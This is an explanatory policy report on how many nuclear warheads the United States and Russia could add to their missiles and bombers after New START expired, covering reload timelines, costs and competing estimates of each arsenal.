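The Tridents carried far fewer warheads than the eight that START I counted for each missile. In March 2021 the United States had 912 warheads on 206 deployed Tridents, an average of 4.4. But the load per missile probably did not fall while New START was in force. The Congressional Research Service estimated that in 2010 the Tridents carried 1,152 warheads, or four on each of the 288 missiles on 12 submarines. The Navy had evidently done most of its downloading before New START took effect, and it later deployed fewer missiles.

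On 5 February 2018, when the limits took effect, the United States had exactly 800 launchers and bombers, but only 652 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,350 deployed warheads. Part of the shortfall was temporary, because missiles didn't count as deployed while their submarines were under maintenance. The United States could have added 200 warheads that day without exceeding the warhead limit of 1,550.

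### Russia's smaller and fuller force

Russia, by contrast, was already below New START's limits on deployed warheads and on deployed missiles and bombers in February 2011. It was only 65 over the limit of 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers.

| | US warheads | US deployed missiles and bombers | Russian warheads | Russian deployed missiles and bombers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | 1,800 | 882 | 1,537 | 521 |
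| September 2016 | 1,367 | 681 | 1,796 | 508 |
| February 2018 | 1,350 | 652 | 1,444 | 527 |

Russia's warhead count rose well above 1,550 before it fell. Kristensen, in *New START Data Shows Russian Warhead Increase Before Expected Decrease*, attributed the rise mainly to new Borei-class submarines, which entered service before Russia had retired older weapons. He correctly expected the count to drop by the deadline, while some American commentators took the rise for a buildup.

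The increase was legal because no treaty ceiling on warheads bound either country for just over eight years. START I expired in December 2009, and the Moscow Treaty lapsed before its own deadline. New START had no interim limits, and its ceiling did not apply until February 2018.

In February 2018, Russia averaged 2.7 counted warheads per deployed missile or bomber, and the United States averaged 2.1. Kristensen, in *New START Data*, linked the difference to the two countries' ICBMs. Russia put several warheads on many of its ICBMs to make up for having fewer missiles, while the United States had downloaded all of its ICBMs to one warhead each. He considered the gap in launchers unhealthy for long-term stability and wanted a later treaty to address it.

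The averages do not show how many warheads could be added, because that also depends on each missile's capacity. In March 2010 Kristensen judged that Russia's deployed missiles were loaded close to capacity. Russia had thousands of extra weapons in storage but few empty places on its missiles, which limited its upload potential. The United States had both warheads in storage and many empty places on its missiles.

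### Why American negotiators protected the empty places

A lower limit on launchers would have narrowed this difference. Pifer reports that in 2009 Russia proposed a limit of 500. With 1,550 warheads on 500 missiles and bombers, the average load would have been 3.1 warheads, compared with 2.2 under New START's limit of 700. The United States would have had to put its warheads on fewer missiles, leaving fewer empty places for additional warheads.

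Kristensen wrote that the United States resisted restrictions on its upload capability and that the high launcher limit protected that capability. He did not explain why, but the Obama administration's 2010 Nuclear Posture Review suggests a reason. According to the Congressional Research Service, the review called for enough ICBMs, submarine missiles and bombers to "hedge effectively". Bush administration officials had made a similar argument in 2002, when they said openly that they wanted to be able to reverse the reductions.

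Upload was one consideration among several. Pifer noted that counting actual loads suited the Navy, which put different numbers of warheads on different Tridents. The United States also wanted to keep most of its existing missiles, submarines and bombers.

### The ratification debate

Upload was not a main issue in the Senate debate, at least as the Congressional Research Service describes it. Most of the amendments it mentions concerned missile defense, conventional long-range weapons, verification and Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010, and Russia's parliament followed in January. The Russian ratification law addressed missile defense, conventional weapons and the modernization of Russia's forces.

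The White House presented New START as a cut of about a third, from 2,200 permitted warheads to 1,550. Ford (2010) pointed out in *The “New START” Agreement* that neither country had to reduce its stockpile, because the treaty did not limit non-deployed warheads. Measured from the Moscow Treaty's lower figure of 1,700, the cut was less than 9 percent.

Ford, a former State Department official, also showed how far the bomber rule could distort the total. The United States then had 44 nuclear-capable B-52s, able to carry 20 weapons each, and 16 B-2s, able to carry 16:

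(44 × 20) + (16 × 16) = 1,136

With one warhead on each of its 450 ICBMs and 336 Tridents, the United States could have 1,922 weapons ready for use, but its total under New START counting rules would have been 846. Ford criticized how the White House had presented the numbers. He did not offer the difference as a reason to reject the treaty, and he thought that extra weapons on bombers would do little harm.

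Supporters of ratifying the treaty disagreed about whether the American reserve was an advantage. Pifer counted the ability to reload as a benefit because it gave the United States a way to respond to Russian cheating. Kristensen thought the growing disparity with Russia made it imperative for the United States to cut its missiles and bombers as well as its reserve warheads.

A later Pentagon assessment is relevant to Pifer's argument. According to Kristensen, the Pentagon concluded in 2012 that Russia could not gain a militarily significant advantage through any plausible expansion of its strategic forces, even by cheating. If the Pentagon was right, the United States had little need to reload in response to Russian cheating, unless the Pentagon had already assumed that the United States would reload.

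## How warheads are put back and how long it takes

Reloading mostly involves storage, transport and maintenance. Workers take warheads out of storage and prepare them for use, and trucks carry them to a base. A crew then opens or exchanges the front end of each missile and returns the missile to alert, ready to launch at short notice. Estimates for the United States range from days for the first bombers to several years for the whole ICBM force.

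The most specific official estimates come from the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Posture Review* (2002), a classified document that leaked in part. It described a "responsive force" of stored warheads that the United States could return to service in weeks, months or years. Bombs could leave storage in days or weeks, while adding warheads to one squadron of 50 ICBMs could take up to a year.

| Change to the American force | Published time | What sets the pace |
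|---|---|---|
| More weapons for bombers | Days or weeks | Transport from central storage |
| More warheads on submarine missiles | About six months, perhaps longer | Each submarine's return to port |
| More warheads on ICBMs | Several years | Crews, convoys, suitable warheads and buses |
| Missiles in disabled submarine tubes | Several months to years | Conversion work and spare missiles |
| Missiles in the 50 empty silos | Several years | Crews and spare missiles |

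### Getting the warheads ready

The United States keeps some stored warheads complete and others without the parts that wear out, such as batteries and the supply of tritium. Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen that boosts the explosion and slowly decays. In 2002 the Arms Control Association put each group at about 2,500 warheads.

Restoring an incomplete warhead takes longer if it is in poor condition or has missed the upgrades that active warheads received. The time also depends on the supply of parts, particularly tritium, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *The Potential Costs of Expanding U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2020).

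The Navy also needs enough RVs to reload its submarines. Vice Admiral Wolfe, who runs the Navy's strategic missile programs, told a House subcommittee that the Navy had not delivered a complete new aeroshell, the outer shell that protects a warhead during reentry, since the 1980s (Wolfe 2026, *FY 2027 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*). Until the country can build aeroshells again, the Navy will have to use existing ones.

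### Bombers

Bombers are the quickest to reload because nobody has to take a missile apart, and many of the weapons are already at the bomber bases. Knox (2026) estimates in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, an analysis for the Union of Concerned Scientists, that the bases hold about 300 of the 780 weapons assigned to bombers. The rest are in an underground complex in Albuquerque, New Mexico, and special trucks could bring them to the bases within weeks under normal procedures.

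Crews would still have to load the weapons onto the aircraft. FAS estimates that they could load those already at the bases within days or weeks. The United States took its bombers off alert in the early 1990s, and live weapons on aircraft are more exposed to accidents and terrorist attacks. A government could therefore move more weapons to the bases without loading them.

Returning the 30 converted B-52s to a nuclear role is a separate job. According to a 2018 Russian letter quoted in TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*, the Air Force had removed a few components and disconnected and capped some wiring.

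Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot at a think tank tied to the Air Force, said in 2024 that the service could probably reinstall the parts without much difficulty. Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, expected the work to cost "a great deal of money" on top of the upgrades the B-52s already need. In December 2024, Congress authorized the work to begin after New START ended, but did not order it or set a schedule.

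Having more nuclear-capable B-52s would not by itself provide more usable weapons. The only nuclear weapon the B-52 can carry is an air-launched cruise missile. The Air Force general responsible for nuclear policy and planning told the same subcommittee that this missile entered service in 1982 with a planned life of ten years (Gebara 2026, *FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*). Its replacement is still in flight testing.

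### Submarines

Submarines have to come into port to take on more warheads. An Ohio-class submarine typically spends about 11 weeks at sea and five in port, so most of the fleet passes through port within four months. If the Navy added the warheads during these normal visits, a full reload would take at least four months.

Knox says that putting warheads back on the whole submarine fleet would take about six months, citing a 2025 seminar talk by the analyst James Howe. FAS says "many months", because the submarines would have to return to port in rotation. Neither publishes a calculation. The Navy could call submarines back early, but it would then have fewer at sea, where they are hardest to attack.

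A reload would also strain a few facilities. The Navy processes missiles and equips submarines at Kings Bay in Georgia, Bangor in Washington State and a site on Florida's east coast. Wolfe asked Congress to pay for removing bottlenecks there and adding surge capacity. Spending in fiscal year 2026 had already raised the number of missiles the facilities could process, though Wolfe gave no figures. From fiscal year 2030 the Navy also has to load missiles on the new Columbia-class submarines, which will replace the Ohio class.

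The Navy could add missiles as well as warheads by reopening the 56 tubes it disabled under New START. A July 2025 budget law provided $62 million for conversion work after 1 March 2026, about $1.1 million per tube. FAS expects the work to take several months, if not years, and to face considerable opposition within the government.

The reopened tubes would also need missiles. Wolfe said that making more of the current Trident is not practical because some parts are obsolete and the industry that made them has shrunk. Until the next version, due in 2039, the missiles would have to come from the existing stock, which also supplies flight tests and the British submarine force.

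### Land-based missiles

ICBMs take longest because crews have to travel to the missiles, which are in silos spread across five states. A guarded convoy has to take the new payload to each silo. The crew then takes the missile off alert, opens the silo, exchanges the front end and checks the missile before returning it to service. The Air Force already does this kind of work for maintenance, but a reload would require far more of it.

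The Air Force has three ICBM bases, each with three squadrons. If every base reloaded one squadron a year, the slowest pace in the 2002 review, the whole force would take three years. Knox, again citing Howe, also expects reloading to take several years because of shortages of workers and facilities. The job could be smaller than the three-year calculation assumes, since only about half the missiles appear able to carry three warheads now.

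The limit depends on the type of warhead. Minuteman IIIs carry either the W78 or the newer W87. Knox counts up to three W78s per missile but only one W87, though TWZ says it is unclear whether a Minuteman III could carry several W87s. FAS links the three-warhead missiles to the Mk21A reentry vehicle rather than the W78. This looks like a mistake, because the Mk21A is meant for the next ICBM, and *U.S. Air Force Tests Mk21A Reentry Vehicle for Sentinel ICBM* (Satam, 2026) reports that the Air Force was still testing it in October 2026.

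Some missiles may also lack a suitable bus. On the day New START expired, TWZ's *What The Sunset Of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* reported that at least some deployed Minuteman IIIs would need a different bus before they could carry several warheads. The article cites no official document for this, but it reproduces a social media post in which William Alberque, an arms control specialist, accepted the point. The claim is consistent with what the Senate Foreign Relations Committee expected in 1995, which was that the missiles would be switched to single-warhead buses. There seems to be no public count of how many of the old buses survive. If there are too few, the Air Force would have to build or refit buses before finishing the reload.

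After New START expired, Air Force Global Strike Command, which operates the ICBMs and bombers, told TWZ that it "maintains the capability and training" to put multiple warheads on the Minuteman III force. It said it could also make every B-52 nuclear-capable if the president ordered it. Before the treaty expired, General Thomas Bussiere, who then led the command, had said it was "ready and prepared to execute" such an order, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Ready to Deploy More Nukes Once Arms Control Treaty Ends*.

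There is good evidence that the Air Force can put multiple warheads back on its ICBMs, since it has continued to fire some test missiles with several unarmed reentry vehicles. This evidence does not show how long reloading would take, what it would cost or how many missiles could be reloaded. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of U.S. Strategic Command, told senators that the country needed to examine what reloading the ICBMs would take.

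### The empty silos and the Sentinel program

The Congressional Budget Office says the most straightforward way to add deployed missiles would be to refill the 50 silos that the Air Force emptied under New START. Taking the missiles out and storing them was expected to cost about $20 million, and putting them back might cost a similar amount. But FAS expects refilling the silos to take several years.

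The main difficulty is again the supply of missiles. The Air Force has a limited number of Minuteman IIIs and uses some each year in test flights, so every missile it returns to a silo leaves fewer for testing. Tests matter more as the missiles age. In March 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, Cotton's successor, acknowledged the need to balance testing against the demands of an aging force, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Sentinel delays keep pressure on aging Minuteman III, STRATCOM says* (2026).

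In 2020 the Air Force had another reason to leave some silos empty. It planned to refurbish its Minuteman silos for the next ICBM, the Sentinel, and wanted spares while it did so. That reason is weaker now that the Air Force has decided to build new silos. It may have to buy land for 120 of them (Hadley, 2026, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*).

Sentinel is nonetheless likely to slow a reload, because both efforts would need money, facilities and skilled crews at the same three bases. Sentinel's projected cost had already risen from $77.7 billion to about $160 billion by 2024, and the Pentagon ordered the Air Force to restructure the program. Losey (2026), in *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile*, reports that the restructuring was due to finish by the end of 2026 and that the first missiles should enter service in the early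 2030s.

Gebara's testimony shows that the Air Force would put modernization ahead of uploading warheads onto its ICBMs. Gebara praised the missiles' "potential for multiple warhead upload" but said that any change to the force must reinforce the modernization program and not compete with it.

The buildings where crews store and prepare the warheads are another constraint. Gebara said many of the Air Force's Cold War facilities are failing. A replacement at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming was due to start operating in early fiscal year 2027, and one at Malmstrom in Montana should follow before the end of the decade. The Air Force was still deciding what to build at Minot in North Dakota, which serves both ICBMs and bombers. A reload in the next few years would have to use old facilities at two of the three bases.

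### The military price of a full load

Extra warheads make a missile heavier and shorten its range. The Congressional Budget Office notes that a fully loaded ICBM might not reach every target now assigned to it, so planners might have to give it different ones. Submarines might have to patrol closer to their targets, as they did during the Cold War. They would then spend more time traveling between port and patrol area and have fewer places to patrol.

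A full load also makes small strikes harder. A missile carries all its warheads when it launches, so the smallest strike a submarine can make uses eight warheads if every missile is loaded with eight, rather than four if each is loaded with four. The submarine still has only 20 missiles to launch. A president who wanted to hit one or two targets would have to use far more of the force than the attack required, or use another weapon.

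For this reason FAS doubts that the Navy would fill every place and thinks an increase of about half the theoretical maximum is more realistic. The Navy could keep a few lightly loaded missiles on each submarine for limited strikes and fill the others.

Putting several warheads in one silo also makes that silo a more attractive target, an objection that both Knox and the Congressional Budget Office raise.

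### What the Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2020

The Congressional Budget Office's 2020 study is the fullest official account of the costs. Congress asked what the Pentagon would have to spend if New START ended and the United States returned to the warhead levels of three earlier treaties. For each level, the office compared adding warheads to existing or planned missiles with buying more missiles, submarines and bombers. Throughout, it counted warheads as the United States did under the Moscow Treaty, which includes weapons stored at bomber bases.

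| Warhead level | Approach | One-time cost | Added cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow Treaty (1,700) | Keep current plans | None | None |
| START II (3,000) | Add warheads only | About $0.1 billion | None |
| START II (3,000) | Buy more missiles, submarines and bombers | $114 billion to $172 billion | $3 billion to $8 billion |
| START I (6,000) | Fill the missiles and buy as little as possible | $88 billion to $149 billion | $4 billion to $10 billion |
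| START I (6,000) | Keep one warhead per ICBM and buy much more | $410 billion to $439 billion | $24 billion to $28 billion |

*Costs are in 2020 dollars and cover the Defense Department only.*

Adding warheads alone would take "a few years" if enough suitable ones were available. Extra missiles, submarines and bombers would take much longer, probably until at least the late 2030s or early 2040s, because the study assumed they would come at the end of production runs already planned.

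Much of the appeal of empty places is that the owner has already paid for the missiles, so the estimated cost for the same 3,000 warheads is $100 million instead of more than $100 billion. But the $100 million is best read as a minimum. The Congressional Budget Office based it on what the Pentagon had reported spending to remove warheads under New START, so it may leave out any new buses for the Minuteman IIIs. It also excludes the Energy Department's costs for restoring or making warheads and the Pentagon's costs for new storage buildings.

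Those costs could be large. One of the study's examples for the planned future force has 3,000 warheads: 1,408 on submarine missiles, 810 on ICBMs and 782 assigned to bombers. At the time, the whole stockpile held about 3,800 warheads, including incomplete ones and some for short-range use. The study concluded that few if any ways of reaching 3,000 would avoid making new warheads. It roughly estimated that a new warhead would cost $15 million to $20 million, including a new plutonium core. If the START I level required 3,000 new warheads, they would add $45 billion to $60 billion to the totals in the table.

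The estimates for buying more missiles are also out of date, because they assumed that Sentinel would go into refurbished silos and were made before the program's costs doubled. There appears to be no newer official estimate for a reload as a whole. The Congressional Budget Office (2025) counted $309 billion in budget plans for modernizing delivery systems and their weapons from 2025 to 2034, but that is the cost of the force already planned. The $62 million for submarine tubes pays for only one part of an expansion.

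### Russian reloading times

Much less is public about Russia. Knox expects Russia, like the United States, to need weeks for bombers, months for submarines and years for ICBMs, but cites no Russian source for these times. FAS also thinks Russia faces similar constraints and could load its bombers fairly quickly.

Some current and former American officials expect Russia to move faster. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, told senators two days before it expired that Russia had "the capacity and experience to succeed" in a rapid upload campaign. Her opening statement, in the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript *Strategic Competition in an Unconstrained, Post-New START Treaty Environment* (2026), gave no timetable. She cited a congressional commission's 2023 finding that Russia's active warhead and missile production lines would let it expand its forces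 if it discarded the treaty's limits.

Russia's active factories would help it most in replacing parts and making new warheads, RVs and buses, which is where the United States is weakest. They would do less to speed up work at submarine bases and missile sites. Russia's advantage would therefore probably matter less in the first months and grow over a long buildup. Knox adds that the war in Ukraine may have reduced Russia's production capacity.

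## How large the upload potential is

An estimate of upload potential for a whole arsenal starts with the empty places on each type of missile:

empty places = missiles deployed × (most warheads each can carry − warheads each carries now)

If storage holds fewer suitable warheads than there are places, the smaller number counts. Adding the types together gives the total for the force.

The result is a theoretical maximum. Planners would probably want fewer warheads, since a full load shortens a missile's range and makes small strikes harder. A third figure, the number of warheads crews could load by a given date, starts near zero and grows for several years. Writers use "upload potential" or "upload capacity" for all three figures, although for American submarines the maximum is about twice what planners would probably want.

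Most public figures come from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), whose researchers estimate each country's arsenal in the *Nuclear Notebook*, a regular column in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. FAS also published a shorter estimate for both countries when New START expired in February 2026. The Notebooks are more detailed and differ from the February estimate in a few places.

### The American force

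FAS estimates that about half of the 400 deployed Minuteman IIIs could go from one warhead to three:

200 × (3 − 1) = 400

*United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same number by counting warheads. It estimates that the United States has up to 800 warheads for its ICBMs, of which 400 are on missiles.

The missiles with room for more warheads carry the W78 in the older Mk12A reentry vehicle. The American Notebook confirms that FAS was wrong in February to link them to the Mk21A, which the Air Force plans to start receiving only in fiscal year 2032. The mistake does not affect the estimate of 400 added warheads, but the Notebook also says that these missiles could carry "two or three" warheads each. If they carry two, the United States could add only 200.

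Refilling the 50 empty silos would not raise the total either, because all 800 ICBM warheads would already be on missiles. It would add room for at least 50 more warheads, but the Air Force could only spread the same 800 over more missiles.

For submarines, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives the treaty count for September 2022, when 220 deployed Tridents carried 981 warheads. A Trident can carry eight, so the empty places came to

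220 × 8 − 981 = 779

The United States planned to deploy up to 240 Tridents, and Kristensen and colleagues estimate that they now carry about 970 warheads:

240 × 8 − 970 = 950

They estimate the total supply of Trident warheads at up to 1,920, exactly enough to fill 240 missiles. FAS's February estimate of 800 to 900 extra warheads falls between the two results. The difference depends mostly on how many submarines are in maintenance.

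FAS considers adding 400 to 500 warheads more realistic. If the Navy left two missiles on each of 12 submarines with a single warhead for limited strikes, 2 × 12 × 7 = 168 warhead places would stay empty. To add only about 450 warheads, the Navy would also have to load the other 216 missiles with six or seven warheads instead of eight.

The bombers can carry more nuclear weapons than are available for them. According to Kristensen and colleagues, 18 B-2s and 42 B-52s have nuclear missions. Each B-2 can carry 16 bombs and each B-52 can carry 20 cruise missiles, so together they have room for 1,128 weapons. Only about 805 weapons exist for them, including about 500 cruise missiles. The Notebooks already count the 300 weapons at bomber bases as deployed, so loading the rest would add about 505.

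The United States could add 1,855 warheads (400 + 950 + 505) to the 1,670 it has deployed. New START had ruled out adding nearly all of the missile warheads, because the last published American count under the treaty was 1,419, which was 131 below the limit.

### The Russian force

In February, FAS estimated that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its ICBMs, 200 to 300 to its submarine missiles and hundreds to its bombers. In May, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that Russia's 324 ICBMs carry about 892 warheads and could carry up to 1,092, which leaves room for only 200 more.

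Most of the 200 empty warhead places are probably on the SS-18s. Russia has about 40 of these old heavy missiles, each able to carry ten warheads, and Kristensen and colleagues think it removed some of their warheads to meet New START's limit. If all 200 empty places are on the SS-18s, they now carry about five warheads each on average. Russia also has about 207 Yars missiles, which can carry three warheads each, and most of the rest are single-warhead Topol-Ms.

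The published details are enough to reconstruct the submarine estimate. Russia has five Delta IV submarines, whose missiles carry four warheads each, and eight Borei submarines, whose Bulava missiles can carry six. Every submarine has 16 missiles. Kristensen and colleagues assume that one submarine of each class is in maintenance and that Russia has no warheads for it. The most the others could carry is

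(4 × 16 × 4) + (7 × 16 × 6) = 928

If the Bulavas carry four warheads instead of six, the total is

(4 × 16 × 4) + (7 × 16 × 4) = 704

These match the Notebook's figures for the maximum and for the warheads now deployed. The whole difference of 224 therefore depends on the Bulavas carrying four warheads each, and the Notebook says only that Russia "may" have reduced them to that number. If they already carry six, Russia's submarines have no upload potential.

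Russia has about 586 weapons for its bombers. About 200 may be at two bomber bases, and the other 386 are probably in central storage.

| | Deployed now | FAS in February: could add | Notebooks: maximum | Notebooks: could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ICBMs | 400 | 400 | 800 | 400 |
| US submarines | 970 | 800–900 in theory, 400–500 in practice | 1,920 | 950 |
| US bombers | 300 | Up to 800 weapons, including those at bases | 805 | 505 |
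| **US total** | **1,670** | | **3,525** | **1,855** |
| Russian ICBMs | 892 | About 400 | 1,092 | 200 |
| Russian submarines | 704 | 200–300 | 928 | 224 |
| Russian bombers | 200 | Hundreds | 586 | 386 |
| **Russian total** | **1,796** | | **2,606** | **810** |

*Weapons stored at bomber bases count as deployed.*

The Russian total can be compared with U.S. Strategic Command's March 2026 estimate that Russia has about 2,600 warheads for its strategic forces. According to Kristensen and colleagues, this was the first time in more than three decades that the U.S. government had said how many warheads it thinks Russia has.

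The close match is only limited evidence that the estimate is accurate. A year earlier, *Russian nuclear weapons, 2025* (2025) gave 1,718 deployed strategic warheads and 1,114 in storage, or 2,832 in all. The estimate of stored warheads has since fallen by 304, and some of that drop probably reflects a revision toward the official number rather than a real change in Russia's arsenal. The tables from SIPRI, a Swedish research institute widely cited on nuclear arsenals, do not provide a separate check, because they summarize the Notebooks.

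The Russian estimate also conflicts with Kristensen and colleagues' statement that Russia appears to have stayed below the New START limit. It puts 892 + 704 = 1,596 warheads on missiles, 46 more than the treaty allowed for missiles and bombers together. If Russia did stay below the limit, some missiles carry fewer warheads than estimated, and Russia has at least 46 more empty places on its missiles and at least 46 more warheads in storage.

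### What could be added in a given time

Bombers take days or weeks to reload, submarines take months and ICBMs take years, so the two countries would reach the totals in the table in stages. In the first weeks, the United States could add up to 505 bomber weapons and Russia up to 386.

If both countries also finished their submarines within a year and completed a third of the work on their ICBMs, the United States would have added as many as 1,588 warheads (505 + 950 + 133), or roughly 1,040 to 1,140 if the Navy added only 400 to 500. Russia would have added as many as 677 (386 + 224 + 67). These figures are rough, especially for Russia, because little is public about its crews and facilities.

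Payne and Schneider (2025) make a comparable forecast for American missiles in *Deterrence Requirements and Low-Cost Nuclear Upload Options*. Writing in June 2025 for the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank that favors uploading, they thought the United States could reload all its Tridents and almost half its Minuteman IIIs by mid-2027 if it started promptly. On their figures, that would add about 950 warheads in two years.

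### The higher estimates

The institute's American total is a little lower than FAS's, although the institute is known for higher estimates. Payne and Schneider expect the Tridents to go from about 960 warheads to 1,626 and the Minuteman IIIs from 400 to about 1,000. With 716 to 784 bomber weapons, the force would have 3,342 to 3,410 weapons, compared with 3,525 in the FAS researchers' Notebook.

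Their Trident figure works out to just under seven warheads on each of 240 missiles. They mention reports that a Trident can carry 14 but do not use that number, because that load might shorten the missile's range too much. Their estimate is therefore closer to what planners might accept than to a physical maximum.

Their estimate for the Minuteman III, 1,000 warheads, is higher than FAS's. To reach it with 400 missiles, the Air Force would have to put three warheads on 300 of them and one on each of the rest. If it also refilled the 50 empty silos, 275 of the 450 missiles would have to carry three, and the rest one. Either way, it would need 1,000 suitable warheads, 200 more than Kristensen and colleagues think it has.

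Schneider (2026) quotes two other comparisons in *The INF Treaty and New START*. FAS estimated in 2022 that full uploading would give the United States 3,570 warheads and Russia 2,475. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control on President Joe Biden's National Security Council, put the totals at roughly 3,700 and 2,800. All these estimates of the US total lie between about 3,300 and 3,700.

The main dispute is about Russia. Schneider (2023), in *How Many Nuclear Weapons Does Russia Have?*, argued that Russia could upload as many as 2,000 more warheads than FAS estimated. The two estimates differ mainly in how many warheads each missile can carry. According to Schneider, FAS took most of its loads from numbers the Soviet Union declared in 1990 and its Bulava figure from a declaration more than 15 years old. Russia has since replaced or improved nearly all its missiles, and many of the new ones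 can carry two or three times the declared load, according to Russian press reports.

The FAS researchers' own Russian Notebook contains some of the evidence for heavier loads. A 2022 Russian state media video indicated that the SS-18's bus has room for 14 warheads, though Kristensen and colleagues believe four of the places hold decoys. Some analysts think a newer version of the Delta IV's missile could carry ten small warheads instead of four.

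Schneider also suspects that Russia has more missiles than it declared. The commander of its missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, has said at least five times since 2013 that about 400 ICBMs are on duty. Schneider infers that Russia may have hidden mobile missiles or be able to reload its launchers. But the number may be a stock phrase, since it did not change while Russia replaced its old missiles with fewer new ones.

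Even taken at face value, these claims account for less than half of the 2,000:

- four more warheads on each of 40 SS-18s: 160
- six more on each of the 64 missiles aboard four Delta IVs: 384
- 76 undeclared ICBMs with three warheads each: 228

The total is 772. The rest would have to come from much heavier loads on the Yars and Bulava, or from the Sarmat, the heavy missile that will replace the SS-18. Russia's defense ministry says the Sarmat will carry up to 20 warheads. At that load, Sarmats in 46 silos could carry 920 warheads, compared with 400 on today's SS-18s. Kristensen and colleagues expect each Sarmat to carry closer to ten warheads, as the SS-18 does, plus decoys. They judged that no Sarmat was on duty in March 2026, though Russia announced a successful test in May.

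In 2019, Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, gave an estimate between those of the two camps. Schneider quotes her as saying that Russia could add several hundred warheads to its existing ICBMs, or by some accounts a thousand.

### Changing the assumptions

Some Russian missiles may well be able to carry more warheads than FAS assumes, as Schneider argues, but the extra capacity matters only if Russia has warheads to fill it. If Strategic Command is right that Russia has about 2,600 strategic warheads, only about 800 are not already on missiles or at bomber bases. By the Notebook's estimates, 386 of those are bomber weapons, which leaves 424 for missiles.

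The table below changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row.

| Assumption | Empty places | Matching warheads in storage | Upload potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US ICBMs:** 200 missiles go from one warhead to three | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| The same 200 go from one to two | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| 300 missiles go from one to three | 600 | 400 | 400 |
| **US submarines:** 240 Tridents can carry eight each | 950 | 950 | 950 |
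| Only 220 Tridents are deployed | 790 | 950 | 790 |
| 240 Tridents can carry 14 each | 2,390 | 950 | 950 |
| **Russian missiles:** loads as in the 2026 Notebook | 424 | 424 | 424 |
| The Bulavas already carry six | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Every missile can carry twice as much | 2,444 | 424 | 424 |
| Twice as much, and Russia has 3,300 strategic warheads | 2,444 | 1,118 | 1,118 |

Lower capacities or fewer missiles reduce the result immediately, but higher capacities or more missiles increase it only if the country has more warheads to load. Doubling the load of every Russian missile would create about 2,000 new places for warheads, roughly Schneider's number, but Russia could not fill any of them from the stock the Notebook describes.

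Schneider infers the figure of 3,300 in the last row from a remark by General Karakayev, who said that Russia's strategic warheads had fallen by two-thirds from Cold War levels. Schneider puts the Cold War peak at about 10,000. A round fraction in a speech is weak evidence for an exact total, and even 3,300 warheads would exceed the Notebook's total by only about 700, which is roughly a third of the 2,000 that Schneider argued for.

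Russia could also draw on warheads outside its active stockpile. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that about 1,020 retired warheads are still largely intact and waiting for dismantlement. The number that still work and fit current missiles is not public. Over several years, Russia could make new warheads as well.

The cap is uncertain. Schneider objects that FAS's count of Russian strategic warheads is really an estimate of how many the missiles can carry, and the submarine figures support his objection. Kristensen and colleagues assume that Russia has exactly enough warheads to fill the submarines in service, so their count of stored warheads cannot independently confirm their count of empty places. This makes Strategic Command's total especially important to the dispute.

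Schneider estimated 2,000 before the command published that total. Schneider also distrusts official numbers, arguing that the Pentagon has repeatedly underestimated China's arsenal. Kristensen and colleagues, by contrast, think the American military tends to err toward worst-case estimates. The official figure for Russia could be wrong, but it would have to be wrong by well over a thousand warheads for Schneider's highest estimate to be possible today.

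The upper limit on American uploading is more certain, because the government disclosed in 2024 that its stockpile held 3,748 warheads in September 2023. The number that fits on each type of missile is still an estimate. Kristensen and colleagues report that several hundred of the stored warheads are due to retire before 2030. Unless new ones replace them, the upload potential will fall even if every missile stays in service.

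### Which country could add more

Russia has slightly more strategic warheads deployed today, with 1,796 compared with 1,670 for the United States. If both sides loaded as many warheads as they could, the United States would have 3,525, more than double its current number, and Russia would have 2,606, an increase of about 45 percent. In February, FAS said both arsenals could nearly double, but its researchers' later figures do not support that for Russia.

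Submarines account for most of the difference. The United States could add 950 warheads at sea, compared with Russia's 224, because it kept many Trident missiles in service at about half their capacity. Russia met New START's limit with fewer missiles and filled most of them.

Schneider argues that Russia is already ahead and that uploading would at best let the United States catch up. This argument depends on adding as many as 2,000 warheads to FAS's Russian total. If Russia has only the 2,600 strategic warheads that Strategic Command estimates, uploading would put the United States more than 700 warheads ahead, even using Payne and Schneider's own American figures.

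These totals exclude shorter-range weapons. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has about 1,794 of them and the United States about 200, so Russia has the larger stockpile overall even though it has fewer strategic warheads in reserve.

The American lead in unused warhead space should shrink as both countries replace their forces. The 12 planned Columbia-class submarines will have 16 missile tubes each. At eight warheads per missile, the fleet could carry 1,536 warheads, compared with room for 1,920 on today's 240 Trident missiles. Russia plans 12 Borei-class submarines, which could carry 1,152 warheads if all were in service. It is also replacing its 78 single-warhead Topol-M missiles with three-warhead Yars missiles, which would add room for 156 warheads.

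## Why states keep a hedge of stored warheads

Without the warheads it keeps in storage, the United States could fill very few of the empty places on its missiles. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it has about 1,930 stored warheads, slightly more than the 1,770 it deploys. American officials say they keep them mainly so that the country can replace a type of warhead that turns out to be defective (a *technical hedge*) or deploy a larger force if relations with a rival get worse (a *geopolitical hedge*). Stored warheads matter more for both purposes because the United States stopped making new ones in the early 1990s and still cannot make many.

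### One stock for two purposes

Suppose a country has 200 missiles with room for two warheads each. It puts one warhead on each missile, using 120 of type A and 80 of type B. Either type fits any missile.

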